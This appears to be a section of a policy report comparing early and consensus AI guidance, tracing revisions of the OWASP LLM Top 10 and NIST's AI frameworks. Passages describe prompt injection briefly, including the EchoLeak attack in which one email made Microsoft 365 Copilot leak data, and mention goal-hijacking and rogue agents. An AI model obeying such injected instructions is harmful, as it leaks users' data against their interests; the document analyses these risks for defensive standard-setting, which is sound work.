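An ISO or IEC committee that isn't ready to issue a full standard can publish a Publicly Available Specification (PAS) or a Technical Specification (TS). A PAS answers an "urgent market need". A simple majority of the participating members who vote can start one, and a simple majority can approve it in a single eight-week ballot. The committee can also adopt a document that an outside organisation has published.

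A TS suits a subject "still under development". It too needs only one eight-week ballot, but must win two-thirds of the votes. A committee can also use a TS to publish a draft that did not win enough votes to become a full standard. Committees could once do the same with a PAS, but ISO (2026) told its members that the rules in force since October remove that option.

Rival specifications on the same subject are allowed, provided none conflicts with an existing international standard. Experts who disagree about how to test an AI system could therefore publish two methods and see which works better, whereas for a full standard they would have to choose one or compromise.

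The two documents differ most in how long they last. Under the ISO/IEC rules, a PAS expires after six years at most, unless the committee converts it into another type of document. The committee must review a new TS within five years, but can then confirm it any number of times, for up to 12 more years each time. A committee that still has no agreement after six years could therefore turn its PAS into a TS and keep it indefinitely.

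Six years is a long time in AI, since ChatGPT is four years old. A committee can set an earlier expiry date, and for AI it probably should. But an expiry date doesn't limit how people use the text before then. Both documents can contain requirements, so a customer could write a PAS into a contract on the day it is published.

### The IETF's grades of maturity

The IETF tells readers more about how far to trust a text. Anyone can post an Internet-Draft. It expires after six months unless its writers update it, and other people should cite it only as "work in progress". *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026) sets out the grades above Internet-Draft. It is a draft of the IETF's new rulebook and had reached its working group's last call for comments in July 2026 (IETF, *Process Document Consolidation (procon)*).

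An Experimental document is outside the standards track, and generally only participants in the experiment should use it. A Proposed Standard must be stable and have no known technical omissions, but it usually doesn't need an implementation yet. If the IETF makes an exception and publishes one with known limitations, the document must state them prominently. An Internet Standard needs at least two independent implementations that work together and are in wide use.

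The IETF expected experience with Proposed Standards to lead to revisions, and its rules once required a yearly review of any that had stayed at that grade for two years. *Reducing the Standards Track to Two Maturity Levels* (Housley, Crocker and Burger, 2011) reported that these reviews had not taken place and dropped the requirement. It also merged the top two of the three grades, in the hope that more specifications would advance. Ten years later, Huston found that only 2.5% had reached the top grade.

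An IETF document by Kolkman gives much the same reason as Huston, that a Proposed Standard is usually good enough. In practice, this provisional grade has become the IETF's normal one. Specifications now get more extensive review before they reach it and little formal review afterwards.

Housley and colleagues saw no sign that the missing reviews had harmed the standards process. That is plausible for networking, where faults soon become apparent. Errors in a list of AI risks are harder to notice, so scheduled reviews matter more for such a list.

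### The WHATWG's living standard

The WHATWG, a group led by Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, maintains the standard for HTML, the language of web pages. It never declares the standard finished. It announced in *HTML is the new HTML5* that it would stop issuing occasional snapshots of the text and calling for comments on them.

WHATWG's *Workstream Policy* gives each standard an editor, who can change the text at any time without a vote, as long as no participant has an unresolved substantive objection. The editor must tag a passage "Objection Pending" when a participant has asked the group's leadership to review it, and may tag unstable text "Under Discussion". About every six months, the editor publishes a Review Draft, mainly so that companies can check it against their patents. This draft leaves out the tagged passages.

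Tagging individual passages is more precise than labelling a whole document. In its generative AI profile, NIST could have tagged only the actions on content provenance that SIIA considered premature.

However, the WHATWG accepts only features that the major browsers are likely to adopt, and excludes ideas that need more testing before browser developers can commit to them. Much AI safety guidance would fail that condition. A text that changes constantly is also hard to cite, which is why the mappings in the OWASP list name exact versions of other frameworks.

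Corrections to the text can also take years to reach users, so a mistaken correction can go unnoticed for years. WHATWG's *Improving interoperability* (2017) gives the example of a 2007 change to how browsers write out preformatted text. Opera adopted it in 2012. The developers of Firefox's engine tried it in 2016, found that it was incompatible with existing web pages, and undid it. The WHATWG also warns that features are very hard to remove, because browser makers don't want to break pages that use them.

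Frequent change may also favour large companies. In 2013, a software developer complained on a mailing list that only major players with large teams could keep up with a living standard. The developer's example was an HTML element that one version of the specification had dropped and another had kept. Van Kesteren, a WHATWG editor, replied that the trouble seemed to come from the snapshot of HTML5 that another standards body, the W3C, maintained separately. Either way, the developer had a problem, because someone had to decide which version to follow.

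### NIST's zero drafts

NIST's pilot project for AI standards is a different compromise. The agency writes a detailed draft in public and then hands it to a formal standards body, which can still change it. NIST launched the project in March 2025 to speed up the work and to involve people who rarely sit on standards committees.

NIST first asks the public which topics to cover. For each topic, it publishes a concept paper or outline, takes comments, writes a full draft, and revises it after further comments. It then submits the revised draft to a standards body as a proposal. NIST limits the pilot to topics with a "science-backed body of work", so it is not trying to standardise the least settled parts of AI safety.

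Dunietz, who leads NIST's AI standards group, writes in *AI Standards Zero Drafts* that the agency offered four topics and chose two. It set aside terms for the structure of AI systems and measures against the risks of synthetic content. One of the chosen topics is testing and evaluation, and NIST took comments on an outline for it until September 2025 (NIST, 2025). The draft will give organisations a general way to plan their tests, without recommending specific methods.

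The other topic is public documentation of AI models and datasets. In July 2026, NIST released a full draft listing the fields that such documentation should or could include. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) describes the draft as the pilot's first document. NIST took comments until 16 September and said the next revision might be the last. As of 30 July, when NIST last updated its project page, the testing text was still only an outline, and NIST had not submitted either text to a standards body.

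It is therefore too early to say whether the pilot saves time. NIST needed sixteen months to produce its first full draft, and the formal process comes after that. A good draft could spare a committee much of the writing, but the members would still have to comment and vote. The pilot may do more to widen participation, because people can comment by email or at listening sessions without joining a committee.

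Zero drafts are also less useful to developers than the other provisional documents. A company could use the July draft as a template today, but NIST expects others to change the text.

### The economics of committees

Economists have studied a similar choice between moving first and waiting for a committee. Farrell and Saloner (1988), in *Coordination through Committees and Markets*, model firms that each prefer their own technology but would rather adopt another firm's than end up incompatible.

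Farrell and Saloner model two ways firms can try to reach a common standard. In a committee, the firms negotiate until one gives way. In a market, a firm can commit irrevocably to its own technology and hope the others follow, but if two firms commit to different technologies at once, they end up incompatible. The committee is slower but more likely to produce a common standard, and it does better overall even after the model accounts for the losses from delay. A hybrid, in which firms negotiate but can also act on their own, does better than the committee alone.

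The hybrid resembles what has happened in AI security, where Wilson published a list while formal committees were still at work. But the model leaves out the main worry about AI guidance, that the early text may be wrong. Manufacturers benefit from agreeing on any plug shape, but a mistaken view of a risk is still mistaken if everyone adopts it. In the model, firms also follow the leader because it cannot reverse its choice. They have less reason to follow a provisional text, since its publisher says in advance that it may change.

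*Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2010, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2012) investigates why the IETF slowed down as the internet became commercial. The data cover 3,521 drafts that working groups received between 1993 and 2003, of which 2,601 were revised at least once. Specifications that became Proposed Standards took an average of 774 days from first submission to final revision, compared with 595 days for documents that the IETF published without endorsing them as standards.

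Both kinds of document go through the same publication process, often in the same working group, but companies have much less reason to fight over text that carries no endorsement. Simcoe therefore used the unendorsed documents to estimate ordinary delays, such as those from a slow chair or a difficult technology. Simcoe measured commercial interest as the share of organisations on each group's mailing list with .com or .net addresses, and called it the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

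Each extra percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to an unendorsed document. Other versions of the comparison produced estimates of 5.4 to 12.3 days. Commercial participation rose by about 30 percentage points over the period, which implies a delay of nearly eight months for a typical standard. The effect was largest in the groups working on applications and data transport, where the technology was changing fastest.

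Committees therefore spend some of their time bargaining, so people who favour waiting cannot assume a slow standard is a careful one. AI standards probably face the same pressure, since the technology changes quickly and companies have a lot of money at stake. But Simcoe doesn't show the delay was wasteful. In the paper's model, some waiting is worthwhile because proposals improve, and Simcoe did not measure what faster standards would have been worth to users.

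The comparison also supports the middle position, because more commercial participation did not slow the unendorsed documents in the same way. This suggests that people argue less over a text when nobody has to comply with it. In one of Simcoe's examples, the IETF published proposed changes to how TCP handles network congestion as an Experimental document. Engineers could try the changes, and the proponents later resubmitted them for the standards track. Even so, 595 days is about twenty months, so the process is still slow without an endorsement.

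### A worked comparison

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on what happens after publication. Suppose that early guidance does 0.5 units of good a month, and that a revision after 12 months raises this to 0.8. Consensus guidance does 0.9 units a month but arrives only at the end of month 36, which is also the ISO and IEC limit for bringing a project to its final vote without an extension.

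Over 60 months, the early guidance produces 12 × 0.5 + 48 × 0.8 = 44.4 units. The consensus guidance is in effect for only 24 of those months and produces 24 × 0.9 = 21.6 units. Because the consensus guidance gains only 0.1 units a month on the revised early guidance, it doesn't catch up until month 288, or 24 years from the start.

If users never leave the first version, early publication still produces 60 × 0.5 = 30 units. Waiting then overtakes it after month 81, when both have produced 40.5 units.

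The result can reverse if the early guidance directs effort at the wrong risk. Suppose the first version does 0.3 units of harm a month. If nobody corrects it, the total after 60 months is −18, and waiting is better. If a revision after 12 months raises its value to 0.8 units a month, the total is 34.8, and publishing early is still better despite the harmful first year.

The calculation has so far assumed that guidance keeps its value as AI changes. Suppose instead that every text loses 0.03 units of monthly value each month until someone revises it or it becomes worthless. The consensus text then produces 13.3 units by month 60. An early text whose writers restore its monthly value to 0.8 units every 12 months produces 34.5, but one that nobody revises becomes worthless within a year and a half and produces 4.4.

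| Invented case, over 60 months | Early publication | Waiting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revision after 12 months | 44.4 | 21.6 |
| Users stay on the first version | 30 | 21.6 |
| Harmful first version, corrected after 12 months | 34.8 | 21.6 |
| Harmful first version, never corrected | −18 | 21.6 |
| Texts go out of date, early text revised yearly | 34.5 | 13.3 |
| Texts go out of date, early text never revised | 4.4 | 13.3 |

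Rapid change in AI is therefore an argument for early publication only if somebody keeps the text up to date. The calculation also leaves out the burden each revision places on the people who have to follow it, which would reduce the advantage of frequent updates.

### What the disagreement turns on

Revision matters most when the first version is bad. With the harmful version above, early publication does better than waiting over 60 months only if the correction reaches users before month 24. The issuer has to find and fix the mistake, and readers then have to switch to the new edition. The correction fails if companies keep citing the old one. Version histories can show whether issuers correct their texts, but not whether readers notice.

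People also disagree about whether using early guidance helps. If an early text has no effect and nobody improves it, waiting yields 21.6 units of benefit and publishing early yields zero. To match waiting over the 60 months, an unrevised text needs to provide at least 0.36 units a month. Wide use doesn't show that a text helps, because a harmful text does more damage when more people follow it. The best evidence would be that organisations using the guidance suffer fewer or less serious failures than similar organisations that don't.

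The choice also depends on whether provisional terms can still be changed. The calculation treats the two texts as alternatives, but under the middle position a body could publish early guidance and replace it with the consensus text after month 36. That would produce 46.8 units over 60 months, more than either choice alone. Waiting could then be better only if the early text did harm before it was replaced or made the consensus text worse.

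Entrenchment could erase the benefit of publishing early. Suppose tools and contracts already depend on the early terms, so the committee has to keep a bad category and its text is worth 0.5 units a month instead of 0.9. Starting early had gained 25.2 units by month 36, but the bad category then reduces the value by 0.4 units every month, which cancels the whole gain by month 99. A body that expects people to use its categories for decades therefore has more reason to be cautious about them than about advice it can replace next year.

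The last source of disagreement is how much is lost by waiting, which depends on what developers can use in the meantime. The calculation assumes that they have nothing. If older guidance already gives them 0.4 units a month, waiting produces 36 units over the 60 months, and the advantage of early publication falls from 22.8 units to 8.4. That is why little was lost by waiting in the case of HAWK and more would be lost in the case of AI agents.

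## Do early versions get corrected? The OWASP list

In the worked comparison, early publication did best when somebody corrected the text. OWASP has published six versions of its list since 2023, and the differences between them show what contributors corrected and how long the corrections took.

| Version | Date | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | May 2023 | Wilson's first draft |
| 0.5 | 1 July 2023 | Six of the ten headings replaced |
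| 1.0 | August 2023 | First version that the project considered finished |
| 1.1 | 16 October 2023 | 35 suggestions addressed, definitions clarified |
| 2025 | 17 November 2024 | Two entries absorbed into others, two added |
| 2026 | 3 August 2026 | Same ten subjects in a new order, one renamed |

Trend Micro dates the first draft to May 2023. Wilson had expected an update every six to twelve months once the first version was out, according to ReversingLabs' *OWASP readies Top 10 for LLM app sec risk*. The project took 13 months to replace version 1.1 with the 2025 edition, released in November 2024 (OWASP, 2024), and more than 20 months to replace that with the current edition (OWASP, 2026).

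### The drafts of 2023

Wilson's first draft mixed up causes and consequences. It had one entry for unauthorised code execution and another for server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests that it shouldn't. Both can happen when an application passes a model's output to other software without checking it. Version 0.5 gave that flaw its own entry, Insecure Output Handling, and listed both attacks among its results. The group also dropped an entry on error handling and one on "inadequate AI alignment", meaning systems whose objectives don't match their intended use. Only prompt injection, data leakage, overreliance and training data poisoning kept their headings.

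OWASP (2023) called version 0.5 a "preview" and asked readers for feedback. One of its precautions against prompt injection was to "filter out potential malicious prompt inputs" by validating what users and outside sources send, which fits the early comparison with SQL injection. This advice lasted at most fifteen weeks. In version 1.1, OWASP (2023) explained that LLMs do not separate instructions from outside data, so there is "no fool-proof prevention within the LLM". OWASP dropped the filtering advice, repeated its earlier advice to limit what the model can access, and told developers to ask for the user's approval before sensitive actions such as deleting emails.

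Filtering still has some value. In *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, the security company Citadelo interprets the current edition as giving filtering a lower priority without rejecting it. But a reader of version 0.5 could have relied too heavily on filtering, a problem the project fixed quickly.

Version 1.1 also corrected a definition. The July draft had called insecure output handling "a type of prompt injection vulnerability", which is too narrow, because an application can mishandle output when nobody has injected anything. In one of the new version's examples, a user asks a chat-based database tool to delete every table, and the tool runs the model's command without checking it.

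OWASP's *Announcing the LLM Top 10 version 1.1 Update* reports that the community made 35 suggestions in the two months after version 1.0 and that the project addressed them all. Some may have been rejected, since addressing a suggestion can mean turning it down. The count also doesn't distinguish between people who had tried the advice and people who had only read it, so it is weak evidence that the list improved through use.

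The editors missed some outdated references. The July draft's entry on training data poisoning, LLM03, refers to "LLM03:2023 - Inadequate Sandboxing", which the group had already dropped. Version 1.1 still links to web pages named after error handling and other discarded headings.

In October 2023, OWASP was already telling developers to treat the LLM as an untrusted user, so the change between its 2025 and 2026 editions is smaller than Dave Hayes of the software company FusionAuth suggests. Hayes told ReversingLabs that the 2025 edition still left some hope that a model could resist being fooled, while the 2026 edition assumes that every model will be fooled.

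### What happened to the 2023 entries

The next table follows the ten entries of version 1.1 through the later editions. The numbers are positions in each list.

| 2023 (version 1.1) | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Prompt Injection | 1. Same name | 1. Same name, wider scope |
| 2. Insecure Output Handling | 5. Improper Output Handling | 10. Same name, wider scope |
| 3. Training Data Poisoning | 4. Data and Model Poisoning | 5. Same name |
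| 4. Model Denial of Service | 10. Unbounded Consumption | 6. Same name |
| 5. Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | 3. Supply Chain | 4. Same name |
| 6. Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2. Same name | 2. Same name |
| 7. Insecure Plugin Design | Absorbed into broader entries | No separate entry |
| 8. Excessive Agency | 6. Same name | 3. Same name |
| 9. Overreliance | 9. Misinformation | 7. Same name |
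| 10. Model Theft | Absorbed, partly into Unbounded Consumption | No separate entry |
| Not listed | 7. System Prompt Leakage | 8. Hidden Context Exposure |
| Not listed | 8. Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 9. Same name |

Some of the renamed entries also cover different risks. Overreliance, which was about people trusting a model too much, became Misinformation, which is about the false output itself. *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, by the security testing company DeepStrike, says that Unbounded Consumption covers attackers who run up a victim's bill as well as those who make a service unavailable. System Prompt Leakage, which concerned the developer's standing instructions to the model, became Hidden Context Exposure, which also covers everything else that the model sees and the user doesn't, such as retrieved documents and tool descriptions.

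OWASP narrowed Model Theft when it merged the entry into Unbounded Consumption. The 2023 entry covered any unauthorised access to a proprietary model, or copying of it. Unbounded Consumption covers an attacker who clones a model by sending it many queries and learning from the answers. An attacker who breaks into a server and copies the model file uses few computing resources, and the current list has no obvious place for that kind of theft.

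The plugin entry shows that guidance about a new product can soon need revision even if the danger remains. The group added the entry in mid-2023 and removed it about 16 months later. Models now reach other software through newer connections such as the Model Context Protocol, and the advice to limit a tool's permissions appears under Excessive Agency.

Entries are also hard to follow from one edition to the next because OWASP numbers them by position. LLM06 meant Permission Issues in version 0.5, Sensitive Information Disclosure in version 1.1 and Excessive Agency in 2025, and it now means Unbounded Consumption. Even specialists lose track, as when Invicti listed Excessive Agency as new in the 2025 edition although it had been eighth in both July and October 2023.

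Between 2025 and 2026, no subject left the list and none joined it. The contributors may have found the right ten categories, or they may have found it easier to widen an old category than to argue for a new one. Prompt Injection now includes instructions hidden in images, audio or video, and instructions that stay in a system's memory after a conversation ends. Improper Output Handling now covers insecure code written by AI assistants. Citadelo counts 122 pages in the 2026 document, up from 46, so the guidance has changed much more than the headings.

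### How far the order moved

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 if they are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For ten entries the formula is

1 − 6D/990,

where D is the sum of the squared changes in position. Between 2025 and 2026, Improper Output Handling fell five places and contributes 25 to D. Unbounded Consumption rose four places and contributes 16, Excessive Agency contributes 9 and Misinformation 4. Four other entries slipped by one place each, and the top two did not move. D is therefore 58 and the correlation is about 0.65.

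Randomly shuffling the ten entries would produce a correlation that high about one time in forty, so the two orders are clearly related. That could be because the risks changed little or because people voted for what they had seen before. The correlation doesn't show whether the new order is better or how much the incident data mattered. Measuring the effect of the incident data would require comparing the final order with the order from the vote alone.

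The earlier editions put 0.65 in context. Eight of the 2023 entries have a clear successor in both later editions. Ranking only those eight gives a correlation of 0.43 between 2023 and 2025, and 0.07 between 2023 and 2026. These figures are rough because the entries are so few, but OWASP's contributors evidently felt free to rearrange the list. They changed the order more in 2024, when they had only their own judgement to go on, than in 2026.

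A lower ranking doesn't mean that a risk has shrunk, either. Advait Patel, a cloud security engineer, told ReversingLabs that output handling dropped because "everything above it got more urgent". A developer whose product runs model-written code should still worry about output handling, even though it is now tenth on the list.

### How OWASP combined votes and incidents

Wilson had wanted to use data from real incidents since 2023. While planning the second version, he told ReversingLabs that it would have "a significant new focus on data gathering". Incident data entered the ranking only in 2026, one edition later than he had promised. Wilson said this was the first time the project had enough incident data.

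The project's automated classifiers were able to sort 86% of the 7,714 incident records by type of risk. The incidents counted for a quarter of the ranking and the practitioners' vote for the rest. According to the project's leaders, a quarter was enough to move an entry by a tier when votes and incidents differed widely.

The weights alone do not explain how prompt injection stayed in first place. Suppose that OWASP had averaged each entry's positions. Prompt injection came first in the vote and at best eleventh in the incident data, so its average would be at least

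0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5.

According to Citadelo, Sensitive Information Disclosure is the only entry near the top that ranks the same in the vote and the incident data. If it was second in both, its average rank of 2 should have put it first. OWASP therefore probably combined scores rather than ranks, or limited how far the incidents could move an entry.

With scores, the size of the lead matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that prompt injection gets 10 out of 10 in the vote and 0 for incidents, while Sensitive Information Disclosure gets 7 and 8. The totals are 7.5 and 7.25, so prompt injection ranks slightly higher. Under these weights, an entry stays ahead of another as long as its lead in the vote is more than a third of its deficit in the incidents. If OWASP had weighted the two equally, the totals would be 5 and 7.5, and prompt injection would rank lower. Its position depends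 on the weights as well as the evidence, and a reader who trusts incident records more than expert opinion could reasonably put something else first.

### Why prompt injection stayed first

OWASP's explanation is that good defence makes the danger less visible. In a passage of the 2026 document quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP writes that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database", which it calls a "defense effect". This problem is familiar in safety work. For example, a country that vaccinates everyone against measles will record few cases, even though the disease is still dangerous.

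The explanation is worth taking seriously because the underlying weakness remains and successful attacks can be severe. In June 2025, researchers disclosed EchoLeak, an attack in which a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, according to DeepStrike, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. A count of incidents gives such an attack the same weight as a trivial one.

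But the same explanation could justify a high rank for any risk that causes few recorded incidents. It also fits awkwardly with Wilson's statement to ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If he is right, it is odd that so few successful attacks are recorded. Developers may now limit what a fooled model can do, so that attacks succeed without causing anything that anyone would report. But Excessive Agency rose to third place because many developers give agents too much access, so OWASP would need evidence that developers are setting these limits.

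The voters may instead have been following earlier lists. Prompt injection has topped all six versions, beginning with Wilson's mostly machine-generated draft. Security specialists who learned about AI risks from the OWASP list would naturally name its first entry when asked for the greatest risk. For the second version, the project surveyed people about the current list. About three-quarters of the more than 100 responses came from people who were new to the project or had only followed it before. New voters can correct old habits, but they are less likely to do so if they read the earlier list first.

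The large changes in the rest of the list count against at least the simplest form of this explanation. People who only copied earlier rankings would not have moved output handling from second place to tenth. Those ranking the entries might still have treated the top one differently, because it is the one people remember best.

Commercial interest might also have helped. The co-leader of the 2026 edition works for the security company Zenity, and wrote in an article on its website that its product detects and blocks prompt injection, covers misinformation only in part, and does nothing about unbounded consumption. The article discloses the co-leader's role and notes that OWASP endorses no vendor. Unbounded consumption also rose four places, which one would not expect if vendors were voting for the problems they sell solutions to.

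The classifiers may also have put the attacks under another category, since prompt injection is often only the first step. EchoLeak began with a malicious instruction and ended with leaked data, so a classifier that had to choose one category could have chosen either prompt injection or sensitive information disclosure. If many records describe the damage but not how the attacker got in, prompt injection will look rare even if it made many of the attacks possible.

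Researchers could test these explanations against each other:

| Evidence | If defences hide incidents | If voters follow earlier lists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logs of attempted attacks on real products | Many attempts, few of which do damage | No more attempts than for lower-ranked risks |
| Attacks on copies of a product with its defences on and off | Damage rises sharply with the defences off | Damage rises little |
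| Incidents at companies with weak defences | Prompt injection is among the most common | Prompt injection is still uncommon |
| Votes by specialists who see unnamed risks in random order | Prompt injection still comes first | Prompt injection drops |

Both explanations could be partly right, in which case the results would be mixed. People could check the classifiers by rereading a sample of records and noting separately how each attack began and what harm it did. OWASP could easily run the voting experiment by showing half its voters the old ranking and hiding it from the rest. Attack logs would be more informative, but they belong to companies that have reasons not to publish them.

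Until someone does this, the vote is decent evidence that specialists still think prompt injection is dangerous, and there is a sound technical reason to agree with them. OWASP's claim about defences is plausible but untested.

Voters ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident data. It finished seventh, two places higher than before, and Invicti thinks it probably should have risen further. The incident count may partly reflect where OWASP looked, because a database of AI harms is likely to contain many cases of false output. Public records can make well-defended risks look small, but they also show where defences are missing. A company that already limits the damage from prompt injection might do more good by spending its next month on misinformation, even though OWASP ranks it six places lower. The list doesn't separate how dangerous a risk would be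 without defences from how much harm it still does with them, which can be different.

### A separate list for agents

OWASP published its first Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025, according to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*, almost eight months before the 2026 edition of its LLM list. The agentic list's entries include attacks that change an agent's goal, misuse of tools, poisoned memory and agents that go rogue.

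The 2026 LLM list is the first to distinguish its scope from that of the agent list. It covers a model used as one component of an application, while the agent list covers a model that can use tools, remember things between sessions and trigger further events. In practice the two overlap. Excessive Agency, the third entry on the LLM list, is mostly about tools and permissions, and OWASP refers readers to the agent list for cases where the model acts by itself. The project's leaders say neither list is complete without the other.

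Adding a list let OWASP respond to a new technology without rewriting a document that people already used. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most LLM applications were simple chat interfaces or single-step tools when the original list began, and that agents had become the norm by 2026. Without the separate list, agent developers would have had to rely until August 2026 on the 2025 edition, which ranked Excessive Agency sixth. But many developers now have to read two lists and work out for themselves how to combine the rankings, because neither list ranks agent risks against LLM risks.

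OWASP is already expanding its guidance on agents. It released a second version of its guide to securing agentic applications on 10 November 2026. In September, the OWASP GenAI Security Project also took over the Agent Control Standard, which is meant to help companies enforce limits on agents while they run.

### Pinned mappings and the old landing page

In the 2025 edition, each entry had its own links to related frameworks. The 2026 edition replaces them with the single appendix, which gives the exact version of each of nine frameworks. If NIST changes the AI RMF next year, the appendix will still correctly describe the version it names, and readers can see that the mapping is out of date. A link without a version would seem current and might be wrong. The reference to Inadequate Sandboxing went wrong this way in 2023. Its label included the year, but OWASP issued four versions that year,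 so the year didn't identify the text.

Pinning does not update the mappings, however, so somebody has to check them whenever one of the nine frameworks changes. OWASP now also has a separate crosswalk, described in its *Resources Library*, that connects 51 vulnerabilities from four of its lists to other frameworks. Having all the connections in one place could help, but the crosswalk could also become another document to keep up to date.

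OWASP has been slower to update its website than its list. In late July 2026, OWASP's *2025 Top 10 Risk & Mitigations for LLMs and Gen AI Apps* accurately described its risks as the "latest". The new edition came out days later and passed 10,000 downloads within 48 hours, but when DeepStrike checked in November, the main page for the list still showed the 2025 entries. A developer who went to that page would have found Excessive Agency ranked sixth, below Improper Output Handling. The new edition, by then about three months old, ranks Excessive Agency third and Improper Output Handling last.

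## Do early versions get corrected? The NIST framework and its profiles

OWASP can publish a new edition of its list whenever its volunteers have one ready. NIST is a government agency, so its revisions depend partly on what Congress and the White House ask for and fund. It revises its AI guidance heavily before finalizing it, but has revised it much less afterwards. The AI RMF is nearly four years old and still at version 1.0, and the generative AI profile is still in its first edition.

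### How version 1.0 took shape

NIST published five texts on the way to the framework, counting its first request for information:

| Date | Text | Days since the previous one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 29 July 2021 | Request for information | – |
| 13 December 2021 | Concept paper | 137 |
| 17 March 2022 | First draft | 94 |
| 18 August 2022 | Second draft | 154 |
| 26 January 2023 | Version 1.0 | 161 |

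More than 240 organisations contributed to the *AI Risk Management Framework*, according to NIST's website. The text changed in substance as well as wording between the first draft and version 1.0. The first draft sorted the qualities of a trustworthy AI system into technical characteristics, socio-technical characteristics and guiding principles, with fairness and transparency among the principles. Version 1.0 has a single list of seven characteristics, which includes fairness and transparency alongside safety and security. NIST expects users of the framework to measure how far a system has each characteristic, whereas an organisation may bear a guiding principle in mind without doing anything further about it.

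The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021, gave NIST two years to produce the framework, and NIST finished 25 days late. The act also requires NIST to update the framework periodically but doesn't specify how often.

NIST therefore set its own date for a review. In *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), it expected to hold one with formal input from the AI community no later than 2028, which could be five years or more after publication. It also promised version numbers that would distinguish minor revisions, such as 1.1, from major ones, and a table describing every change. In the online copy, NIST commits to reviewing the text "regularly" and improving it as the technology, other standards and users' experience develop.

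A companion roadmap lists ten priorities for this later work, including finding out whether the framework is effective. NIST planned to work with users and programme evaluation specialists on ways to collect lessons from the framework's use, and to revise it accordingly. But NIST warned that its involvement in everything on the roadmap would "depend in part on resources available".

### Eighty-eight days for the generative AI profile

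President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, gave NIST 270 days to write a generative AI companion to the AI RMF. NIST asked the public for information in December and combined the replies with the work of a public working group. It released a draft on 29 April 2024 and the final text on 26 July, the 270th day.

The public could comment for the first 34 of the 88 days between the draft and the final version. In its request for comments, NIST (2024) set a deadline of 2 June and warned that it might not consider later submissions. NIST lists 82 submissions, of which 62 arrived on the last day and four after it. NIST's editorial board approved the final text on 25 July, so the staff had 53 days to read most of the comments and rewrite the document.

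NIST rewrote much of the draft, which had 12 risks and more than 400 suggested actions. The final text also has 12 risks, but just over 200 actions, according to the online guide *NIST*. The drop in the count may exaggerate how much advice NIST removed, because some of the remaining items contain several actions. One lists nine factors for organisations to consider when they sort their systems into risk levels, including psychological effects on users and new security vulnerabilities.

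NIST kept the number of risks the same but changed what some of them cover. The draft had an entry called "Toxicity, Bias, and Homogenization" and another on dangerous or violent recommendations. The final text, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), puts hateful and stereotyping content in the same entry as violent content. A separate entry, "Harmful Bias or Homogenization", covers discrimination, unequal performance and overly uniform outputs. The first entry, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, covered only information in the draft and now also includes design capabilities.

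The final text also shows signs of haste. A footnote still uses the draft's name for the entry on violent content. One action is tagged "Civil Rights violations", which isn't among the 12 risks. NIST also directs readers to tables in Appendix B, but Appendix B is a list of references. These slips are about as harmless as the traces of discarded headings that OWASP's editors left in their list, but the slips show that 53 days was a tight schedule for so large a revision.

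### Whose comments made a difference

NIST did not say which suggestions it accepted, so the only way to trace a comment's influence is to compare what the commenter requested with what changed. SIIA, the software trade association, is a useful test case because it objected to several specific features of the draft.

One of SIIA's objections was to the "foundational" label on most of the draft's actions. The final text doesn't use that label and gives each action a number, a description and a list of the risks it addresses. NIST adds that not every action applies to everyone who develops or uses AI. This is what one would expect if NIST had accepted SIIA's argument.

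SIIA had less success with content provenance, which it considered too immature for so much detailed advice. Six of the first 51 actions in the final profile still mention it by name. In one of them, NIST advises organisations to measure how well their chosen method works, and gives cryptography, watermarking and steganography (hiding information inside a file) as examples. SIIA had feared that NIST would endorse a single method, but NIST avoided this by naming several.

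SIIA's third objection was that auditors lacked agreed tools for outside audits. The final profile still recommends independent evaluations, but in proportion to the risks an organisation has identified. This may be a compromise with SIIA, but dozens of other companies and associations also commented, and several could have asked for the same things.

Content provenance persisted because NIST had limited its working group to four subjects: governance, content provenance, testing before release, and incident disclosure. The suggested actions mostly deal with those four. Commenters could persuade NIST to improve an action, but those who wanted less about provenance were arguing against the document's plan.

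The plan also disadvantaged people who worry mainly about future systems. Apollo Research, METR and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which all study dangers from advanced AI, sent comments. NIST limited the profile to risks for which it already had empirical evidence and left out "speculative risks" that might arise in more advanced systems. It did advise developers to plan tests for dangerous capabilities before building highly capable models, and to have a plan for halting a system whose risks are unacceptable.

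In one footnote, NIST directly credits unnamed commenters with pointing out that "hallucination" makes an AI system sound human. NIST uses "confabulation" for the same fault.

### The profile since July 2024

NIST wrote in the profile that future revisions "will include" further risks and actions as generative AI developed and new evidence appeared. More than 28 months later, it has not published a revision.

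The gap is clearest for AI agents. None of the profile's 12 risks is about systems that act on their own, although some of its advice on security and suppliers would apply to them. OWASP had the same gap in its list and filled it in December 2025 with a separate list for agents. A company that relies on NIST's profile has to work out which of the 200 or so actions matter for an agent and what they leave out.

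Some of the evidence in the profile is also old. NIST reported that, according to research that was recent at the time, LLMs gave people planning a biological attack little more help than a search engine. It limited this finding to the models available when the studies took place. A reader today needs to know whether it holds for current models, which are much more capable. On cyberattacks, NIST noted that LLMs could already find "some vulnerabilities" and write code to exploit them. Two years later, Claude found the weakness in HAWK that expert reviewers had missed.

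The AI RMF itself has probably gone out of date more slowly than the profile. Its advice to organisations is to assign responsibility for AI, understand how they use it, measure the risks and act on the results, which is reasonable for almost any system. The profile had to be more specific to be useful, so it needed revision sooner.

### What the revoked order left behind

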